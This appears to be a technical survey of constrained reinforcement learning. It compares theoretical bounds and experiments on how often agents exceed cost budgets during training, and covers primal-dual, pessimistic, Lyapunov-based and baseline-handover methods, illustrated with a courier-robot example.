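HΔ/ζ is a worst-case loss. If the courier's budget fell by 0.1 to 1.9, the robot would take the fast route 30% of the time and earn 7.2 instead of 7.33. This loss of 0.13 is 4/3 times the margin, where 4/3 is the critical price from earlier sections. If caution reduced reward only slightly, the agent could use a wider margin and would need less data. But the lower bound shows that some problems require the full number of episodes.

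The algorithm also requires the value of ζ in advance. Vaswani and colleagues show that a learner with a simulator can estimate it to within a factor of two from about SA/((1−γ)³ζ²) extra samples, which is fewer than strict feasibility already requires. The factor 1/ζ² also appears in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025), which covers tasks that never end.

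### What the bounds do not promise

The bounds for strict feasibility do not require every policy that collects data to be feasible, as *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) notes in its review of them. Some of the billion training episodes in the example may therefore use policies that are over budget. Liu and colleagues also bound the violation during learning, but with the signed measure, in which episodes under budget cancel episodes over budget.

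The guarantee covers one constraint on expected cost, in problems small enough to list every state. It assumes the agent starts without data, although experience from earlier tasks may reduce the number of episodes it needs.

### Problems with too many states to list

A robot with a camera almost never sees exactly the same image twice, so a bound proportional to the number of states is useless to it. Low-rank CMDPs replace the number of states with a number of features m. They assume that

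P(s′ | s,a) = φ(s,a) · μ(s′),

where φ(s,a) is a list of m numbers describing the current state and action, and μ(s′) is a list of m numbers describing the next state. Suppose the next image depends only on whether the courier is heading into a crowd, an empty street or a doorway. Then m = 3, however many different images the camera can produce.

Some earlier work, including *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (2025), assumes that the learner already knows the features φ. Two papers from October and November 2026 study agents that have to learn them.

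The October paper, *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), gives a method that learns in rounds. Each round, the method samples a state that the previous policy would reach and takes three more actions, some of them random. It then fits φ and μ to all the transitions so far and plans with bonuses and a penalty on cost. If all the extra actions are random, the total signed violation of the policies it returns grows no faster than √K over K rounds.

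If a robot actually takes the random actions, the bound must count them too. Suppose a fraction k^(−p) of the actions in round k are random. Over K rounds, the bound for the returned policies is then proportional to K^(1/2+p), because less exploration makes the features harder to learn. The random actions add a term proportional to K^(1−p). The two terms grow at the same rate when p = 1/4, so the total is proportional to K^(3/4).

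Dividing the total violation by the number of rounds, K, gives the average violation per round. Halving this average takes four times as many rounds if the total is √K, and 16 times as many if it is K^(3/4).

A second version of the method bounds the cancellation-free violation, which counts only policies over budget, so policies under budget cannot offset them. This bound grows as √K for the returned policies and as K^(7/8) when violations from random actions are included. Zhou and colleagues state that their guarantees do not ensure that each episode is safe during learning. The proofs assume that the learner chooses from a finite set of candidate models that includes the true one, and that it fits models and plans exactly.

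In *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) propose MFRLC, a method that learns φ without estimating μ. Its bounds on lost reward and signed violation both grow as K^(3/4). Each round uses one episode that counts towards these totals and 2H further runs, some cut short, that collect data for learning the features and do not count. With H = 6, the bounds therefore exclude any violations in 12 of every 13 runs. Liu and colleagues leave open whether √K is possible when the features are unknown. Zhou and colleagues reach √K for returned policies, but they work in a discounted setting and collect data differently.

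### A test in which a longer horizon defeats the learner

Liu, Xiong and colleagues tested MFRLC on a simulated combination lock. The agent sees noisy images and has three actions. "Forward" moves it one place along a hidden chain, "stay" does nothing, and "hazard" incurs a cost of 1 and either moves it back or permanently ends its progress. The agent earns a reward of 1 only if it chooses "forward" at every one of the H steps. Its cost budget is 1 per episode. One variant of the lock has five actions. The table gives the best reward that MFRLC reached, averaged over five training runs.

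| H | Actions | Chance of success at random | Best reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 1 in 729 | Close to 1 |
| 8 | 3 | 1 in 6,561 | 0.69 |
| 6 | 5 | 1 in 15,625 | 0.57 |
| 12 | 3 | 1 in 531,441 | 0.02 |

Increasing the horizon H from 8 to 12 steps makes a random success 3⁴ = 81 times less likely. MFRLC almost never earned the reward at H = 12, even with longer training.

The difficulty here is finding the reward. The constraint does not prevent success, because "forward" has zero cost and the best policy uses none of the budget. But an agent searching for the reward by acting at random for 12 steps would incur a cost of about 3 per episode.

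The factor of 81 applies to random exploration. An agent that could see its hidden position and received bonuses for rarely tried actions could build on the steps it had already learned. The bound SAH³/ε² would then grow only about fivefold from H = 8 to H = 12, including the effect of the longer chain's additional states. MFRLC's bound grows by a factor of 3.4, but the neural network version in the experiment replaces the feature-learning step with a simpler one that the proof does not cover.

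### Reusing old experience

Deep learning methods usually train on much less data than the worst-case bounds require. For example, Milosevic and colleagues trained their C3PO agents for 10 million steps, or 10,000 full-length episodes. Neural networks can use regularities in a task that worst-case bounds ignore, but they offer no comparable guarantee.

Many of the methods described so far, including CPO and C3PO, are on-policy, meaning they collect new data with the current policy for each round of updates and then discard it. Off-policy methods store and reuse their experience, so they need less new data, but they have more trouble staying within the cost budget. In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) attribute this to cost critics that tend to underestimate cost and to exploration that ignores it. Off-policy agents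 often collect data with a more exploratory policy than the one they are training, and the budget usually applies only to the policy being trained.

*SGPC* adds that a reward critic trained mostly on data from over-budget policies can be unreliable once the policy is within budget. During each update, SGPC tries small random changes to the policy's action and uses the cost critic to look for a nearby action predicted to exceed the budget by less. It trains the policy towards that action until the predicted cost is within budget. On Safety Gymnasium tasks, this reduced violations and swings in cost while keeping reward similar or higher. SGPC does not restrict the actions the agent takes while collecting data.

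COX-Q, the method of Li and colleagues, does restrict them. It shifts each exploratory action in a direction that could raise reward, judging by an optimistic estimate from several critics. If the predicted cost is over budget, it corrects the direction so that, according to the critics, reward does not fall and cost does not rise. It then limits the size of the shift to

min(η, (d − Q)/s),

where η is the usual maximum, Q is the predicted cost and s is the rate at which cost rises in the chosen direction. If cost would rise and Q is already over budget, the shift is zero. Suppose the courier takes the fast route with probability p = 0.2, at an expected cost of 1.6. Cost rises by 3 per unit of p, so the same rule would let it explore with p up to 0.2 + 0.4/3 = 1/3.

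To counter underestimated costs, COX-Q has its critics predict a range of possible totals instead of a single average. On some tasks, it pools these predictions and discards the lowest.

Li and colleagues compared five methods in three simulated driving scenarios, with 512,000 training steps and 2,000 test runs in each. PPO-PID is on-policy and the others are off-policy. CAL uses deliberately high cost estimates, and ORAC explores optimistically without limiting the cost incurred while collecting data. The table shows totals across the three scenarios. Unsafe events are collisions and leaving the road, and in the tests they also include serious traffic violations.

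| Method | Unsafe events in training | Unsafe events in 6,000 test runs | Test runs that timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-PID | 14,179 | 933 | 0 |
| SAC-Lag | 5,290 | 330 | 2 |
| CAL | 3,958 | 253 | 19 |
| ORAC | 10,641 | 152 | 985 |
| COX-Q | 4,582 | 138 | 5 |

COX-Q had fewer than half as many unsafe events as ORAC in training, and slightly fewer in the tests. CAL was safer than COX-Q during training in all three scenarios but less safe in the tests. Small differences may be due to chance, because each method had only one training run per scenario.

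None of the methods came close to the cost limit of 0.01 per run. Each unsafe event adds 10 to the cost, so the limit allows one event per 1,000 runs, and COX-Q had 23 per 1,000 in the tests. Li and colleagues set the limit near zero so that the agents would stay over it and the correction to the direction of exploration would often apply. The driving results therefore test that correction, but they are weak evidence of whether COX-Q can keep to a realistic limit.

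Results on simpler robot tasks, with ten training runs each, give better evidence on that question. On running tasks with a speed limit, COX-Q kept the cost incurred during data collection near or below the budget, especially from the middle of training onward. On navigation tasks, it exceeded the budget early in training but finished within it, and it earned much more reward than the on-policy methods. Costs are rare in these tasks, and the critics at first underestimated them. The new exploration rule made little difference here because it can limit only the cost that the critics predict.

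## How often and how badly are constraints broken during learning?

An agent can finish training within its budget and still have exceeded it many times on the way. Researchers measure this by adding up the excess cost over the K episodes of training. They use two different sums:

signed violation = Σₖ (C(πₖ) − d)

cancellation-free violation = Σₖ max(0, C(πₖ) − d)

Here C(πₖ) is the expected cost of the agent's policy in episode k. Episodes under budget can offset episodes over budget only in the signed sum. Many papers call the sum without this offsetting "strong violation".

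The two sums disagree about the courier, which primal-dual training left repeating the routes fast, slow, slow.

| Trip | Route | Excess cost | Signed total | Cancellation-free total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fast | +2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | Slow | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | Slow | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | Fast | +2 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | Slow | −1 | 1 | 4 |
| 6 | Slow | −1 | 0 | 4 |

After 3,000 trips the signed total is zero, but the cancellation-free total is 2,000 and keeps growing by 2 every three trips. A guarantee is useful if the total grows more slowly than K, because the average excess per episode then shrinks towards zero.

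Lost reward, or regret, can cancel in the same way. The best feasible policy earns 7.33 per trip, so a slow trip loses 1.33 and a fast trip gains 2.67. Over a full cycle, the signed regret is also zero. The robot's signed totals are therefore the same as if it had always followed the best feasible policy, even though it never does.

Both sums use expected cost, so a courier that goes fast with probability 1/3 on every trip has no violation by either measure.

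### An open question about primal-dual methods

In 2020, researchers could prove only signed bounds for primal-dual methods. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) analyses four algorithms that learn in an unknown environment. Two solve a version of Altman's linear program before every episode, and their cancellation-free violation grows no faster than √K. The other two adjust a Lagrange multiplier, and the proofs bound only their signed violation.

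The linear program avoids cancellation because it matches estimated cost to the budget in every episode, so it misses only by its estimation error. The algorithm uses deliberately low cost estimates so that it doesn't rule out good policies too early. Suppose its estimates are 0.2 too low for both of the courier's routes, at 3.8 and 0.8. It then takes the fast route with probability 0.4, which gives an estimated average cost of 2 but a true average of 2.2. The error and the excess over the budget both shrink as trips accumulate.

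The drawback is computation. With 20 states, 4 actions and 50 steps, the more accurate of the two programs has on the order of 80,000 variables, and the agent has to solve it again for each episode. Primal-dual methods need much less computation, and most deep learning methods for constraints build on them. Efroni and colleagues believed that the weaker guarantee for primal-dual methods came from the methods, not from a weakness in the proof, but they left open whether a primal-dual method could do better.

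### Making the current policy settle

Müller and colleagues showed in 2024 that one can. Their algorithm adds two terms to the usual objective:

R(π) − λ(C(π) − d) + τ · entropy(π) + τλ²/2.

Training adjusts the policy to raise this quantity and the multiplier λ to lower it. Entropy measures how random the policy's choices are, and τ sets the strength of both terms.

Without the entropy term, the courier's best policy switches abruptly from always taking the fast route to always taking the slow one as λ rises past 4/3. Adding the term makes this change smooth, and the best odds of taking the fast route become exp[(4 − 3λ)/τ]. At τ = 0.1, the probability of taking the fast route is 73% when λ = 1.3 and 38% when λ = 1.35. Each λ then has exactly one best policy, which can be random.

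The λ² term makes the price decay a little at each update:

λ ← max(0, (1 − ατ)λ + α(C(π) − d)).

Together the two terms damp the swings in price and policy, so the current policy converges, not only the average of past policies. But it converges to a slightly wrong policy. The price stops moving when the excess cost equals τλ. At τ = 0.1, the courier settles at a price of 1.35 and a cost of 2.13, a little over budget. At τ = 0.01, the cost settles at 2.01, but the swings take longer to die out. Müller and colleagues balance the two effects by setting τ to K^(−1/7), which is 0.14 for a million episodes.

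The algorithm was tested on small random problems with 5 states, 5 actions and 5 steps, in which reward and constraint conflicted by design. The unregularised method kept exceeding the limit throughout the run, while the regularised one settled. Changing the unregularised method's learning rate changed how fast it swung but didn't make the swings smaller. The unregularised method looked better by the signed measure. The test used hand-tuned settings because, with the settings from the proof, the benefit of regularisation takes many episodes to appear.

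### How much does the bound promise?

Müller and colleagues prove that cancellation-free violation and regret both grow no faster than K^0.93 over K episodes. The bound on average violation per episode therefore falls as K^(−0.07), which is a drop of 28% between ten thousand episodes and a million. Halving this bound takes about 20,000 times as many episodes. If the bound on total violation grew as √K, halving the average would take four times as many.

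A bound on the total also limits how often large violations happen. Each episode that exceeds the budget by at least ε adds at least ε to the total, so a total of B allows at most B/ε such episodes. With K = 1,000,000 episodes and ε = 0.5, ignoring constant factors, a total of √K = 1,000 allows at most 2,000 such episodes, or 0.2%. A total of K^0.93, about 380,000, allows up to 76%. For any fixed ε, this share still goes to zero as K grows, which a signed bound doesn't guarantee.

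A bound on total violation doesn't guarantee that any particular episode is safe. A total of 1,000 could come from 500 fast trips by the courier, each 2 over budget, or from 100,000 episodes, each 0.01 over. The bound doesn't distinguish between these cases, and the 500 fast trips could all come in a row.

Training with a budget slightly smaller than the real one can keep most episodes within the real budget. If the agent trains with a budget of d − ε, any episode that exceeds the real budget d exceeds the training budget by more than ε. When total violation over K episodes grows as √K, setting ε to K^(−1/4) leaves at most K^(3/4) episodes over the real budget. In a million episodes that is about 32,000, or 3%, again ignoring constants. The margin ε is then 0.03, which would reduce the courier's reward by about 0.04 per trip.

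### A price with only two values

Within months, *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) reduced both bounds to √K, the best possible rate. Its method uses no regularisation and sets the multiplier to zero if a low estimate of the policy's cost is within budget. Otherwise, it sets the multiplier to (H + 1)/ζ, just above the largest value the optimal multiplier can take.

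Such a switch doesn't make the swings worse, as the courier example shows. Each trip's score is its reward minus the price times its excess cost, so the best feasible policy always scores 7.33. Under the ordinary primal-dual rule, the courier repeats a cycle of fast, slow and slow trips. The prices for these trips are 1, 2 and 1.5, and the scores are 8, 8 and 7.5. Every trip scores higher than the best feasible policy, so the score doesn't discourage the cycle.

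If the penalty is instead 2 for each unit over budget and zero when the policy is within budget, a fast trip scores 10 − 2 × 2 = 6. A slow trip also scores 6, with no credit for its unused budget. Both fall 1.33 short of the best policy, and the shortfalls add up to 4 per cycle. Stradi and colleagues update the policy gradually, using a method designed for rewards that change arbitrarily between episodes. This keeps the total shortfall from growing faster than √K, so the courier can't repeat the cycle forever. The penalty of 2 is 0.67 above the critical value of 4/3, so each unit over budget adds at least 0.67 to the shortfall. The violation therefore can't grow faster than √K either.

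The method requires the Slater constant ζ in advance, and the factors multiplying √K are large. In the example with 20 states, 4 actions and 50 steps, an episode's cost can't exceed 50. Without constants and logarithms, the violation bound of Stradi and colleagues falls below 50 per episode only after about 25 trillion episodes. The bound for the better linear program of Efroni and colleagues does so after about 1.4 million. Stradi and colleagues report no experiments, so it is unclear how much of this difference would show up in practice.

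### How fast does the last policy converge?

Many primal-dual guarantees apply only to a mixture policy, which is awkward to deploy because it requires storing thousands of policies. In *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) study how much computation it takes for the last policy itself to come within ε of both the best reward and the constraint limit.

They start from dual descent, a slow but stable procedure that solves the entropy-regularised problem almost completely for each value of the Lagrange multiplier before changing the multiplier. They then show that a single policy update per value is enough if the multiplier moves in small steps, because the best policy changes little from one value to the next. Starting from a policy that is already nearly optimal for the first value speeds this up further.

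| Method | Policy updates needed | Extra work to halve ε |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues | 1/ε¹⁰ | 1,024 times |
| Lu and colleagues, one update per price | 1/ε⁵ | 32 times |
| The same, with a good starting policy | 1/ε³·⁵ | 11 times |
| Lu and colleagues, nearly full solution per price | 1/ε² | 4 times |

The rates leave out constants and logarithmic factors. In the table, Müller and colleagues' result applies to episodes of fixed length, and Lu and colleagues' results apply to discounted tasks. Making just two policy updates for each value of the Lagrange multiplier lowers the exponent from 3.5 to 2.75. Unlike several earlier analyses, Lu and colleagues' analysis doesn't assume that an episode can start in any state.

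These are large improvements on the 1/ε¹⁰ rate, which is closely related to K^0.93, but their scope is narrower. The main theorems assume that the algorithm can compute the reward and cost of every policy exactly, so they measure how much computation it needs rather than how much experience. They also cover only the last policy, so they don't show how far the earlier ones went over budget.

### Choosing controllers for a quadrotor and a building

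The best experimental evidence on cancellation-free violation comes from a simpler problem, where the agent makes one choice per episode. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh, 2026) simulates a small four-rotor drone and a building with heating and cooling. Before each flight, the learner sees the drone's starting state and payload and picks one of six controllers to bring it to a height of 1 metre. Fast controllers track the target well but overshoot it, and the budget is an average overshoot of 1.75 cm. In the building, the learner sees the weather forecast and picks one of eight thermostat schedules for the day, trying to save energy while keeping discomfort to an average of 10 kelvin-hours a day outside 21–25.5 °C.

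Their method calculates a new price in every episode. It predicts each option's performance and cost, then finds the lowest price that keeps the predicted average cost within budget. If the predicted cost jumps across the budget at that price, the method mixes the choices on either side of the jump so that the predicted average cost equals the budget. With accurate predictions and no extra exploration, the courier would get a price of 4/3 and a one-in-three mixture immediately. Past surpluses don't affect the price, so the learner can't use them to exceed the budget later.

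Pandit and colleagues compared the new method with a primal-dual method and a "virtual queue" method, both of which set the penalty weight from the accumulated signed excess. Over ten runs, the new method's cancellation-free violation was 6 to 9 times lower. On the drone, its cancellation-free regret was 57, against 94 for the primal-dual method and 88 for the virtual queue. In the building, it had the lowest regret from about the 7,000th episode onward.

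Much of the difference arose early in training. The older methods start with a penalty of zero and took about 10,000 flights to settle, and more than half of their violation on the drone came from that phase. The new method settled within 1,000 flights. The older methods also kept oscillating afterwards, and exceeded the budget about four times as often as the new method on the drone and nine times as often in the building.

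The method needs an upper limit on the Lagrange multiplier, calculated from the Slater constant. When Pandit and colleagues set that limit too low, discomfort in the building stayed near 29 kelvin-hours a day, almost three times the budget. Tight budgets also slow learning. In the flight task, no choice of controllers gets the average overshoot below about 0.44 cm. Regret after 20,000 flights was 104 with a budget of 0.5 cm, compared with 2 with a budget of 2 cm.

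The budget applies to the average over starting conditions, so the drone may regularly overshoot by more with some payloads. Pandit and colleagues prove similar bounds for a budget that applies under every condition, provided each condition allows some choice that is safely within budget. They leave for future work the extension to reinforcement learning, where the agent would also have to work out which of the many decisions in an episode caused the cost.

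### When one step cannot make up for another

Even the cancellation-free sum lets costs offset each other within an episode, because it compares only the episode's total with the budget. For a limit on each step, the corresponding measure is

Σₖ Σₜ max(0, cₜ − dₜ),

summed over every step t of every episode k. Here cₜ is the average cost of the state or action at that step, so a single unlucky outcome doesn't count.

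*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (Xiong, Du and Huang, 2023) studies this measure for costs that depend only on the state. The algorithm initially assumes every state is safe. It marks a state as unsafe once the data show, with high confidence, that the state's cost is over the limit. It then works backwards and also marks any state from which every action has been seen to lead to a marked state.

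Suppose the courier's slow route had no close passes and the robot could only drive forward in the lane to the square. Once the robot is sure that the square is unsafe, one backward calculation marks the whole lane as unsafe and rules out the turn at the junction. The cost critic described earlier needed about 400 trips to carry the same information back. However, the calculation requires listing every state.

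Total violation depends partly on how far unsafe states exceed the limit. If a state exceeds it by g, the agent needs about 1/g² visits to be sure the state is unsafe, because the costs it observes are noisy. Each visit adds g to the total, so the state contributes about 1/g before the agent starts avoiding it. If every unsafe state exceeds the limit by a clear gap, total violation eventually stops growing, apart from logarithmic factors. For the case without such a gap, Xiong and colleagues prove a bound that grows with the square root of the number of steps.

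*Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) extends this to costs that also depend on the action and may change from step to step. A safe policy must exist, but the agent doesn't need to know one in advance. The next table evaluates both sets of bounds for 20 states, 4 actions, 50 steps and a million episodes, leaving out constants and logarithms.

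| Part of the bound | Cost depends on state | Cost depends on state and action |
|---|---|---|
| Growing part, no clear gap | 32,000 | 447,000 |
| The same part with a gap of 0.1 | 200 | 40,000 |
| Fixed part | 4 million | 4 million |

The fixed part is by far the largest. It covers surprises, in which an action leads somewhere it has never led before. With these numbers there can be 80,000 surprises, each followed by up to 50 steps of violation. This is a worst case, since most actions in a real task lead to only a few places.

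Rare surprises are also the hardest to learn from. If an action leads to a dead end once in 1,000 tries, the agent will typically need about 1,000 tries to find out. Zuo and colleagues prove that this difficulty adds to the regret of any algorithm, even when rewards under safe policies are completely predictable. But constraints can also make learning easier, because ruling out dangerous actions sometimes removes the most unpredictable parts of a task.

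Xiong and colleagues also prove that any algorithm that keeps its regret reasonably low on every problem must, on some problem, violate the constraints by a total that grows at least in proportion to the square root of the number of steps.

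## Can an agent learn without ever breaking the constraint?

Agents trained with the methods in the previous section learn which behaviour breaks the constraint partly by trying it, so they break the constraint while they learn. An agent can avoid this only if it knows something about its task beforehand.

Suppose the courier knows that one of its routes costs 4 and the other costs 1, but not which is which. On its first trip it takes route A with probability q. If A is the costly route, the expected cost is 1 + 3q, which is within the budget of 2 only if q is at most 1/3. If A is the cheap route, the expected cost is 4 − 3q, which is within budget only if q is at least 2/3. No value of q meets both conditions, so any first policy is over budget in at least one of the two cases. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) points out that knowing a safe policy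 exists is not enough to protect a learner that doesn't know which policy is safe.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) describes a harsher version, the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which. It can't ignore an untried action, which may be the best one, but trying it may lead to permanently low reward. Researchers avoid the problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any error, has prior knowledge, or can ask for help.

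Plaut and colleagues take the last option. Their agent asks a mentor what to do whenever its situation is unlike any it has seen. Both its number of questions and its total shortfall in reward compared with the mentor grow more slowly than the number of steps, so it gradually becomes self-sufficient. But the bound on the shortfall grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) over T steps, where n is the number of dimensions that describe a state. Halving the bound on the average shortfall per step takes 16 times as many steps with one dimension and about 4 million times as many with ten.

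Most guarantees of zero violation rely on prior knowledge. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) lists three common assumptions: the agent knows a policy that is strictly within budget, the environment resets regularly, and the agent observes its costs. Resets matter because a policy that is safe from the usual starting point may not be safe from wherever the agent ends up. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) adds that an agent can't stay safe by ending the interaction just before it reaches an unsafe state. Ending the interaction doesn't stop a car that is heading for a wall at full speed, so the car's policy has to remain safe indefinitely from every state it enters.

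### How a safe policy makes room for exploration

A safe baseline policy lets the agent try unknown behaviour with a small probability. If the baseline costs c₀ and no episode can cost more than M, the agent can follow any untested policy with probability

p = (d − c₀)/(M − c₀)

and keep its expected cost within the budget d. This gives the courier's earlier probability of 1/3 when no trip can cost more than 4. If a trip could cost 100, p would be about 1%. With a cost of up to 1 at each of 500 steps, it would be 0.2%. A longer horizon therefore slows exploration unless the baseline's unused budget grows too.

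Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, stress that this approach needs both a known amount of unused budget and a limit on possible damage. If damage has no limit, p falls to zero. They study an agent that can either abstain, for a reward of zero, or follow a task policy that works well on familiar inputs but may do unlimited harm on others. An agent that always acts on its first input can have infinite expected loss. If every input is very unfamiliar, no method can guarantee that the average loss shrinks to zero, because the agent can't find out whether acting helps without risking disaster.

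Liaw and Plaut's agent avoids this problem when some inputs are familiar enough. They assume that reward changes at a limited rate as inputs become less familiar, so the agent can act within a trusted region around the familiar inputs and stop acting in parts of it where the evidence shows harm. The method still requires prior knowledge that abstaining is safe and that the task policy works somewhere.

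### Optimism about reward and pessimism about cost

Mixing in untested policies at random is wasteful, because the agent soon learns enough to rule some of them out and to trust others. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, make better use of what it learns. Their algorithm, OptPess-LP, starts with a policy that is strictly within budget and the value of that policy's expected cost c₀. It estimates the reward and cost of each action as

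reward estimate = observed average + a_r/√N

cost estimate = observed average + a_c/√N,

where N is the number of times the agent has tried that action in that state and step, and a_r and a_c are constants that include a logarithmic factor. Both estimates are deliberately too high. The reward bonus encourages exploration, as in the model-based algorithm described earlier. But that algorithm lowered its cost estimates, while OptPess-LP raises them to keep the agent away from policies that might be over budget.

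At first the cost estimates are so high that even the safe policy appears to exceed the budget, d. The agent runs the safe policy anyway until that policy's estimated cost falls below the midpoint between c₀ and d. From then on, the agent solves a linear program before each episode to find the policy with the highest estimated reward among those with an estimated cost within d.

The midpoint for the courier is 1.5. Suppose the robot knows only that no trip can cost more than 10, so it uses 10 as its estimate for the untried fast route. The next table shows how often it can take the fast route as its estimates improve.

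| Estimated cost, slow | Estimated cost, fast | Highest allowed share of fast trips | True expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 10 | 7% | 1.21 |
| 1.2 | 6 | 17% | 1.50 |
| 1.05 | 4.5 | 28% | 1.83 |
| 1 | 4 | 33% | 2 |

The true expected cost never exceeds 2 because it is never higher than the estimated cost. In the general problem, this holds in all episodes at once with probability 1 − δ, where the designer chooses δ. With δ = 0.05, up to one training run in twenty may include policies that exceed the budget.

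Pessimism can exclude the best policy for a long time, as it does here until the last row, and the agent might then settle on a worse one. The algorithm compensates with extra optimism about reward. In the earlier example with 20 states, 4 actions, 50 steps and a Slater constant of 5, taking c₀ as the lowest possible cost, the reward bonus is 41 times the cost bonus. A bonus that large ensures that some mixture of the safe policy and the best policy is allowed and has an estimated reward at least as high as the best policy's true reward. The agent's chosen policy has an estimated reward at least as high as that mixture's, so any reward it loses comes from estimation errors, which shrink with experience.

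Liu, Zhou and colleagues prove that the total reward lost over K episodes grows as √K, ignoring logarithms. Earlier algorithms lost reward at the same rate, but their violations also grew as √K. Eliminating violations multiplies the lost reward by about H/(d − c₀), which is 10 in the example. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on the opening phase is 40 billion episodes, so the agent may have to run the safe policy for that long before it can try anything else.

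### What remains possible without a known safe policy

Liu, Zhou and colleagues give a primal-dual algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, for an agent that knows the cost c₀ of some safe policy but not the policy itself. The algorithm lowers the budget by a margin that shrinks roughly as 1/√k, where k is the episode number, and adjusts the Lagrange multiplier to meet this tighter budget. The total violation then stays below a fixed number, however long training lasts.

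This guarantee is weaker than it sounds because the total is signed, and the proof depends on unused budget in later episodes to cancel earlier violations. The fixed number is also very large, about 440 billion in the same example, ignoring constants and logarithms. That would allow the agent to exceed its budget by 50 in nearly 9 billion episodes, and no episode can exceed it by that much. Liu, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm violates the constraint in its first episodes.

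Li, Shu and colleagues extend these results to agents with several rewards, such as speed and energy use, and to limits on the expected cost of a single step. If the agent knows a strictly safe policy but not its cost, it can estimate that cost conservatively and still have no violations. If it knows neither, it must first learn a safe policy, and the total violation is again bounded by a constant.

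One version of the algorithm explores before anyone has decided how to weigh the rewards, and can later compute a safe policy for any weighting without further interaction. A courier company could therefore change the relative importance of speed and energy without sending the robot out again.

### Safe episodes in problems with many states

Like Altman's linear program, OptPess-LP is impractical when there are many states. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) replaces the list of states with m known features, as the low-rank models described earlier do. In such a linear CMDP, the paper's algorithm keeps the expected cost of every episode's policy within budget with high probability, and its lost reward again grows as √K.

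The algorithm gives each action a score that combines an optimistic reward estimate with λ times a pessimistic safety estimate, and it chooses actions with higher scores more often. A larger λ makes the policy more cautious. Before each episode, the algorithm repeatedly halves a range of λ values to find roughly the smallest one that keeps the pessimistic estimate within the limit. If even the largest λ fails, it runs the known safe policy.

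Kitamura and colleagues show that it rarely has to do so. The algorithm needs the safe policy only while it is still uncertain about that policy's own safety, and each run of the policy reduces this uncertainty. Once the uncertainty is small compared with the unused budget ζ, policies close to the safe one also pass the pessimistic test. The number of runs is at most about

(m³H⁴/ζ²) log(KH/δ).

The logarithm grows slowly, so with H = 50 and δ = 0.05, going from a million episodes to a billion raises the bound by only a third. But the factor in front of the logarithm is large, at 6.75 million with m = 3 and ζ = 5, so the bound is not useful until training exceeds about 175 million episodes.

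In experiments on several small linear problems, the algorithm never violated the constraint, but an earlier method for linear CMDPs did. The earlier method's computation also grew as K^H, whereas the new algorithm's stays manageable however many states there are. The proof covers a single constraint and a fixed starting state, and assumes that the agent knows the reward and cost functions but not how its actions change the state.

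### From one budget to a check at every step

An older idea uses a safe policy to break the budget for a whole episode into a test for each state. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, borrow it from control theory, where engineers use Lyapunov functions to prove that a system is stable. Here a Lyapunov function L assigns each state an allowance for future cost. The allowance at the start is at most d, and a policy passes the test if in every state

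expected cost now + expected L(next state) ≤ L(current state).

Adding up these inequalities along an episode shows that any policy that passes has a total expected cost of at most L(start), and so is within budget.

The simplest choice for L is the baseline policy's expected future cost. For the courier, that gives L(start) = 1, which permits only the slow route. Chow and colleagues therefore add an allowance in each state, using budget that the baseline leaves unused. If L(start) rises to 2, the courier can go fast one time in three.

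The proof that the best policy passes the test requires the baseline to be close to that policy already. If each step costs at most 1, the proof allows the two policies' action probabilities in any state to differ by at most (d − c₀)/(2T²), where T is the maximum episode length. With 500 steps and one unit of unused budget, the limit is two in a million. If the baseline is further from the best policy, any policy that passes the test is still safe, but the agent may never reach the best one.

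### SOOPER: handing over before the budget runs out

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, a method from ETH Zurich that lets the learner depart further from the baseline and intervenes only when necessary. Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic forecast of the cost still to come if the agent takes the learner's proposed action and then follows the baseline. If the sum is below the budget, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise, the baseline takes over for the rest of the episode.

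Suppose the budget is 10 and the cost so far is 6. If the forecast for the proposed action is 3, the sum is 9 and the learner continues. If the forecast is 4.5, the sum is 10.5 and the baseline takes over.

The baseline can take over safely because SOOPER's check of the last action already included the cost of following the baseline afterwards, and the total was below 10. Handing over now carries out that plan. The first step has no previous check, so the guarantee relies on the baseline being within budget from the start.

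To make the forecast pessimistic, SOOPER trains several neural networks to predict what happens next and uses their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. It adds a penalty for this uncertainty to the predicted cost of every step. In the proof, the penalty's weight is proportional to γ/(1 − γ), so it is about ten times larger at γ = 0.999 than at 0.99. Over long horizons, the agent therefore needs a much more accurate model before it can move far from the baseline.

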